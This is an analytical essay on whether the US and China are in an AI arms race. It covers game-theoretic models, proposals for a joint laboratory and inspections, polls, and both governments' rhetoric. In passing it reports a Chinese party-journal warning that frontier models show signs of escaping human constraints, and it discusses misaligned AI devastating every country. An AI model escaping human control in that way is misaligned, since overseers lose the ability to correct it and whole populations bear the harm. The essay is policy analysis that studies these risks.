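The essayist Gwern grants that America could win the race and asks what it would do then. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, he imagines the United States reaching AGI a year or two before China. The Chinese government realises its mistake and starts a crash programme, helped by the knowledge that AGI is possible and by whatever it can copy or steal. America has perhaps a year to act. It could sabotage Chinese laboratories, bomb them or license its AGI to Beijing, or it could enjoy a year of rapid growth until China caught up. Gwern doubts that an American government would choose any of the drastic options, and if it would not, he sees little point in winning.

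Gwern notes that the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945 but did not follow John von Neumann's advice to attack Moscow while it lasted. Aschenbrenner draws a different lesson from the same history. He answers Gwern by proposing that America offer China a deal once it is clearly winning. America would stay out of Chinese affairs and share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on the spread of superintelligence. He cites the agreement to limit the spread of nuclear weapons as a model. But that agreement came in 1968, nearly two decades after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb, so it is a weak precedent for turning a brief lead into a settlement with the main rival.

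Aschenbrenner would reply that a lead in superintelligence would be much more powerful than the early nuclear monopoly. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition whose technology was a few decades ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war and lost 292 people. He argues that a lead of a year or two could bring a similar advantage, because superintelligence would compress decades of military research into a few years. Swarms of tiny drones might even find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before it could use them.

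Mateusz is more doubtful. He cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and the later war in Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but still could not get the political result it wanted. He also mentions the people of North Sentinel Island, who have kept outsiders away with stone-age weapons. That example shows little, because no modern state has had much reason to overcome them. The three wars are better evidence, though they show how hard it is to govern a country more than how hard it is to disarm one.

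If a lead would not be decisive, racing is much less appealing and coming second is less frightening. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe, the losers could then resist the winner, at least together, and might eventually catch up. In Grace's games, a milder defeat gives a country a reason to hold back even when its rival is certain to build.

### When the lead narrows

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched American systems such as OpenAI's o1, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) doubted that China had really caught up, but argued that if it had, the United States had less reason to race than before.

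They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent is still at the start, should probably run. If both begin at the start and can agree to call off the race, they should. If winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10 and calling it off is worth 0, a runner with a 95% chance of winning expects to gain 9 by racing. A runner with an even chance expects to gain nothing, and would rather call it off if they dislike risk. This case for stopping doesn't depend on any danger that the prize itself is deadly.

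Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has "momentum", meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last because better AI helps to build still better AI. They reply that momentum gives the leader a reason to race, but that level rivals gain the least from each extra investment, and each can cancel the other's gains by matching them. The point about matching is stronger than the point about small gains, because if leads grow by themselves, a small early advantage could be worth a great deal later, even if it brings little power at the time.

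Their argument also depends on an agreement that both runners can trust, since they accept that without one each should "run like mad". They propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory with one chief executive from each country. The two countries would share control, and the tax revenue from its profits, equally. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both would get the most powerful systems at the same time. Inspectors would only need to know whether any AI project in either country was ahead of the joint one, and a project large enough to be ahead would be hard to hide. Aschenbrenner believes that an agreement is least stable when the race is close, and would wait until America was clearly ahead before offering one. But the footrace argument implies that America would then have the least reason to offer generous terms.

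### Racing whatever the risk

*The Nuclear Fallacy*, a January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, gives a bleak version of the case for racing. Nobody would sell a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but a government might build an AGI with the same odds if it believed the alternative was certain defeat and the loss of its sovereignty. Two rival governments may both deploy the technology knowing that it is unsafe.

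This is the "suicide region" of Tan's model, and Tan shows how it differs from ordinary deterrence by comparing it with nuclear weapons. Suppose a nuclear first strike has an even chance of success, and the attacker loses 1 by launching it and a further *D* if it fails. A country that holds back survives, so the prize must be worth more than 2 + *D* to justify attacking, and a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent. With AGI, a country that holds back still suffers *D* if its rival's system is misaligned. With the same odds and fixed loss, the prize for deploying first need only exceed 2, however large *D* is.

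This is a prediction that governments will race, and neither Tan nor the Lowy article recommends racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they deny that any opponent is certain to do so. They argue that each country can influence the other by offering cooperation or threatening to respond.

Tan's equations also suggest a remedy, which is to share the prize. If the loser receives a share *S*, the smallest prize worth racing for is the cost of deployment divided by the product of (1 − 2*S*) and the chance that the AGI is aligned. In the example above, giving the loser a quarter raises that minimum from 2 to 4. With an equal split, no prize is large enough, because coming first brings no advantage. Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory would provide something close to an equal split. It also has a practical advantage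 over a promise to share, which a winner powerful enough to dominate the world could break.

### Everyone is already racing

The simplest objection to Grace is that companies and governments say they are racing and are plainly going as fast as they can. In her 2026 essay, she replies by distinguishing behaviour from incentives, as she does with her chess champions. She says the distinction matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on coordination, on the grounds that their rivals are supposedly bound to continue. Both justifications require racing to be in the racers' interests, and if it is a mistake, somebody might talk them out of it.

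Grace uses an analogy to separate the two ideas. Several cities are each hauling a wooden horse through their own gates, anxious to finish before their enemies do. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers, and nobody knows which. A city can't learn what is inside its own horse by watching how hard the others pull.

The Trojan horse image makes Grace's case look easier than it is. The soldiers in the horse sacked only Troy, so a city that left its horse outside would be safe, and might even be glad to see a rival take one in. Misaligned AI would devastate every country, including those that had refused to build it. A rival's mistake is therefore still dangerous. If China is building AGI for bad reasons, the United States must still decide how to respond, and in Grace's own games the best response at moderate risk is often to build too. Her argument is strongest against the claim that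 the rival cannot be persuaded to stop, because a government that has misjudged its own interests has a reason to stop once it sees the mistake.

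## Whether calling it a race helps to create one

The op-ed's two remaining claims are that talk of an arms race helps the people who want to race, and that the players can leave the game. Relations between the United States and China are the most important test of both.

### How talk could start a race

In a stag hunt, each player passes, or holds back, only if it is confident enough that the other will too. At a 50% risk of doom in Grace's game, a player must think the other is at least 80% likely to pass. Suppose the American and Chinese governments each put that likelihood at 85%. Passing then has an expected payoff of −1.5 and building −1.75, so both pass. Suppose an American leader then promises to win the AI race, and Chinese officials lower their estimate to 75%. Their expected payoff is now −2.5 for passing and −2.25 for building, so they build. The Americans expect this and build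 too, though neither the technology nor the prize has changed.

A rival's promise to dominate may also make losing look worse. Suppose the risk of doom is 60%. If losing has a payoff of −2, passing is the best choice whatever the rival does. But if the rival's speeches convince a government that the payoff from losing is really −10, its best reply to a rival that builds is to build too, and the game becomes a stag hunt.

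How people talk about AI matters less when the risk is outside the range in which Grace's game is a stag hunt. The median researcher's estimate of 5% is outside that range, so someone who accepts both that estimate and her payoffs can't blame the race on how people describe it.

Several writers described the danger before anyone quantified it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race, and worried about corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. An essay in Foreign Affairs (2019) argued that the main danger was the perception of a race, which would prompt every country to rush out unsafe systems. The essay also dismissed fears of a robot uprising, so this worry doesn't depend on Grace's view of doom. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued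 that American AI companies' us-versus-them message wins government support but also gives China a reason to join the race.

### Who gains from the story

There is good evidence that talk of a race has been useful to AI companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, traces American fears to 2017, when China's government announced its aim of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors.

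Companies and investors have since used the argument against safety rules. Andreessen's firm paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models, on the grounds that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice to the Trump administration on its AI plan, and cited the rivalry as a reason to relax copyright limits on training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's view that America should "outrace" China in innovation instead of burdening developers with European-style rules. Lawfare found the same argument in advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws.

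The race story could still be true, and people who fear AI have used it too. Transformer reports that the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because some officials thought AGI might come soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. Two of the think tanks that shaped this policy received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that, under its new name, is Transformer's main funder. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that China does not build powerful AI first, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies argue from the need to win but favor opposite policies, so a government that accepts there is a race still has to decide what to do about it.

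### What the evidence shows about race talk

The closest thing to an experiment on talk of an AI race is part of a survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. According to GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, all respondents first read that "an AI arms race is beginning" between the United States and China. A control group of about 500 people read nothing more, and three groups of similar size each read a short news article. The first article quoted a national security official and called for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

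Everyone then responded to two statements. One favoured more American investment in military AI, even if it worsened the arms race. The other favoured working hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages. These are the shares who agreed somewhat or strongly with each statement, based on the answers in the full report, GovAI (2019).

| Article | More military AI | Cooperation with China |
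|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% |
| Stay ahead of China | 48% | 46% |
| Risks of an arms race | 46% | 50% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 51% |

The articles changed readers' views little. The one clear effect GovAI found was a 27% fall in agreement with military investment among those who read about the risks of an arms race. This figure appears to be a relative fall in the average score, since the share who agreed fell by only three percentage points. Reading the call to stay ahead of China did not increase support for military investment.

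This experiment can't isolate the effect of calling AI a race, because the control group read the same sentence about an arms race as everyone else. It also tested ordinary Americans, not officials of either country. Many respondents saw no conflict between the two policies, and answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

Polls from 2026 are similarly mixed. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43% of Americans considered it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes public opinion as broadly in line with the White House's talk of a race. But Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, based on an April 2026 poll, reports that most voters, when forced to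 choose, preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Americans may want to win but not be willing to take every risk to do so. These polls can't show whether years of race talk formed either opinion.

In June 2026 Cambridge University's Bennett School of Public Policy published a collection of essays against the race framing. According to the school's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), the essays argue that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can become self-fulfilling. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the essays, accepts that countries will compete over AI.

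Harding objects to treating that competition as an arms race. Quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she argues that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will act accordingly, and that they will never feel safe to slow down because nobody knows where the finish line is. The war historian Lawrence Freedman adds that domestic pressures can lock states into such competitions as much as any real need can.

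These arguments rest on plausibility and history, and cause and effect are hard to separate. China announced its ambitions in 2017, before much of the American race talk, so the talk may partly be a response to real rivalry. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how news articles describe AI, treats such language as a barometer of opinion, which suggests that it reflects attitudes rather than creating them. Governments have also acted. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls and China's responses feed each other. If China speeds up, the chip restrictions may explain it better than race talk does.

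The most direct evidence that the wording matters is an anecdote. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the United States published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant had complained about the plan's opening line, which declares a race for global dominance. The participant said the line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

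### Whether China wants the same prize

A race needs at least two competitors trying to win. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) makes this point by quoting a passage that calls the US–China race for dominance largely "a fiction", promoted almost entirely in the West. According to the passage, the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way, though they thought some people believed it had begun.

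China's official plans give this some support. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through existing industries, strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which benefit a country that uses them widely, whoever invented them. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power into one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably require.

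Some Chinese companies do want AGI, as the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said, but they have much less to spend than American companies. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several leading Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI, and think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world.

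Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Transformer, says American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new data centres to create AGI, while Chinese developers are racing to make AI efficient, widely used and part of physical products. He attributes the Chinese approach partly to constraints on China's industry and partly to government policy.

Shortages of chips and capital make China's intentions harder to judge. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital than American ones. A government that concentrates on adoption because it lacks chips might change its priorities if it got them. Advocates of racing can therefore accept this account of Chinese policy and still argue that China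 is a rival held back by American controls.

There is also some tension between the two criticisms of race talk. If Americans have been talking about a race since 2017 and China still isn't racing toward AGI, the talk has done little to draw China in. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, quoted in Transformer, avoids a contradiction by saying that the story is false now but could become true.

### What the two governments say

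US officials have used openly competitive language. The Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, and the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* quotes its epigraph, in which President Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". But the plan made only three substantive references to China. Much of the plan concerned getting other countries to adopt American technology, which is a different goal from reaching AGI first. In January 2026, the Kroc Institute notes, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance".

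Trump's tone had become less consistent by the autumn of 2026, when he began to admit AI's dangers but still made safety conditional on staying ahead. In September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave America far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

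China published its own action plan in the same month as the American one, and used the language of international cooperation throughout. The Australian Institute of International Affairs attributes this to both sincere belief and diplomatic strategy. In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

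The essay matters to Grace's argument because Tegmark's proposal, like any stag hunt, requires the Chinese government to believe that AI is dangerous to whoever builds it. But an essay in a party journal doesn't establish government policy, and a government might worry about losing control of AI but worry more about America.

Talks between the two governments have yielded little that is public. Transformer reported in May 2026 that they were "weighing" official discussions, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead on the American side. Bessent had recently written that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. In talks that July, Chinese officials defended distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs, as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November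 2026). The talks did not settle the dispute. In September, American security agencies publicly accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation.

Researchers have found it easier to cooperate. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* describes a meeting at Fudan University in March 2026, where American and Chinese specialists compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. It also reports that the two governments were not coordinating on regulation, standards or enforcement. Such meetings can supply the technical knowledge for an agreement, but the participants can't commit their governments to one.

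### Catching a cheat

The usual objection to an agreement, which Aschenbrenner makes, is that a country could sign it and build in secret.

Inspections can help even if they are imperfect. In Grace's game with a 50% risk of doom, a government needs to be 80% confident that its rival will comply. If it starts out 50% confident, and inspectors would catch a secret project three times in four and never raise a false alarm, a clean report raises its confidence to exactly 80%.

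When the risk of doom is lower, a government gains by cheating even if its rival is sure to comply, so detection has to lead to a response to deter it. One response is for a government that catches its rival cheating to start building at once, early enough to compete on equal terms. In Grace's game, if both sides believe the risk of doom is 5%, cheating is then a losing choice when the chance of detection is above about 84%. That threshold falls to about 63% if they believe the risk is 20%, and to about 17% if they believe it is 40%.

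This calculation is weakest in assuming that detection comes early enough. Large data centres are probably hard to conceal, but counting the chips at a site doesn't show what they are doing. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantees discussed earlier are meant to address this by building checks into the chips themselves. Better algorithms are even harder to monitor, and if they reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous system, a smaller and less visible site would be enough. Lawfare notes that AI knowledge leaks and that rivals rapidly copy it. This makes a secret lead harder to keep, but also makes it harder to stop dangerous methods from spreading.

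Goldstein and Salib's proposed joint laboratory would give inspectors less to check, but *Pacing the Frontier* said that the tools for a deliberate slowdown did not yet exist. Grace is right that countries can in principle observe each other's compliance, but they would first have to develop many of the tools to do so.

### Slowing down first

Grace's "wild proposal" of a unilateral American slowdown makes sense because a government that planned to race could still make speeches about safety, but it would be less willing to give up real progress. A slowdown could therefore persuade Chinese officials both that America was likely to hold back and that it sincerely thought AI was dangerous.

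The second effect could matter more. In Grace's game, a government that puts the risk of doom at 30% will build AI no matter what its rival does. If an American sacrifice convinced that government that the risk was 50%, it would be willing to hold back, provided it was at least 80% confident that America would too. If it was not convinced, the sacrifice would just improve its chance of winning. America's lead in computing power reduces that danger, but it also makes the sacrifice less convincing, because a country far ahead gives up less by slowing down.

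The nearest real example comes from a company, Anthropic. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

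One company cannot slow the field much while its competitors carry on. A short delay could still be useful as a signal, depending on how others responded. But it is a weak test of Grace's proposal, which was for a whole country to slow down a lot. Chinese officials have little reason to treat one company's training schedule as American policy, particularly when that company also campaigns for tighter controls on the chips China can buy. Anthropic's American competitors are a more likely audience, but by early December they had had only a few days to respond by delaying their own training.
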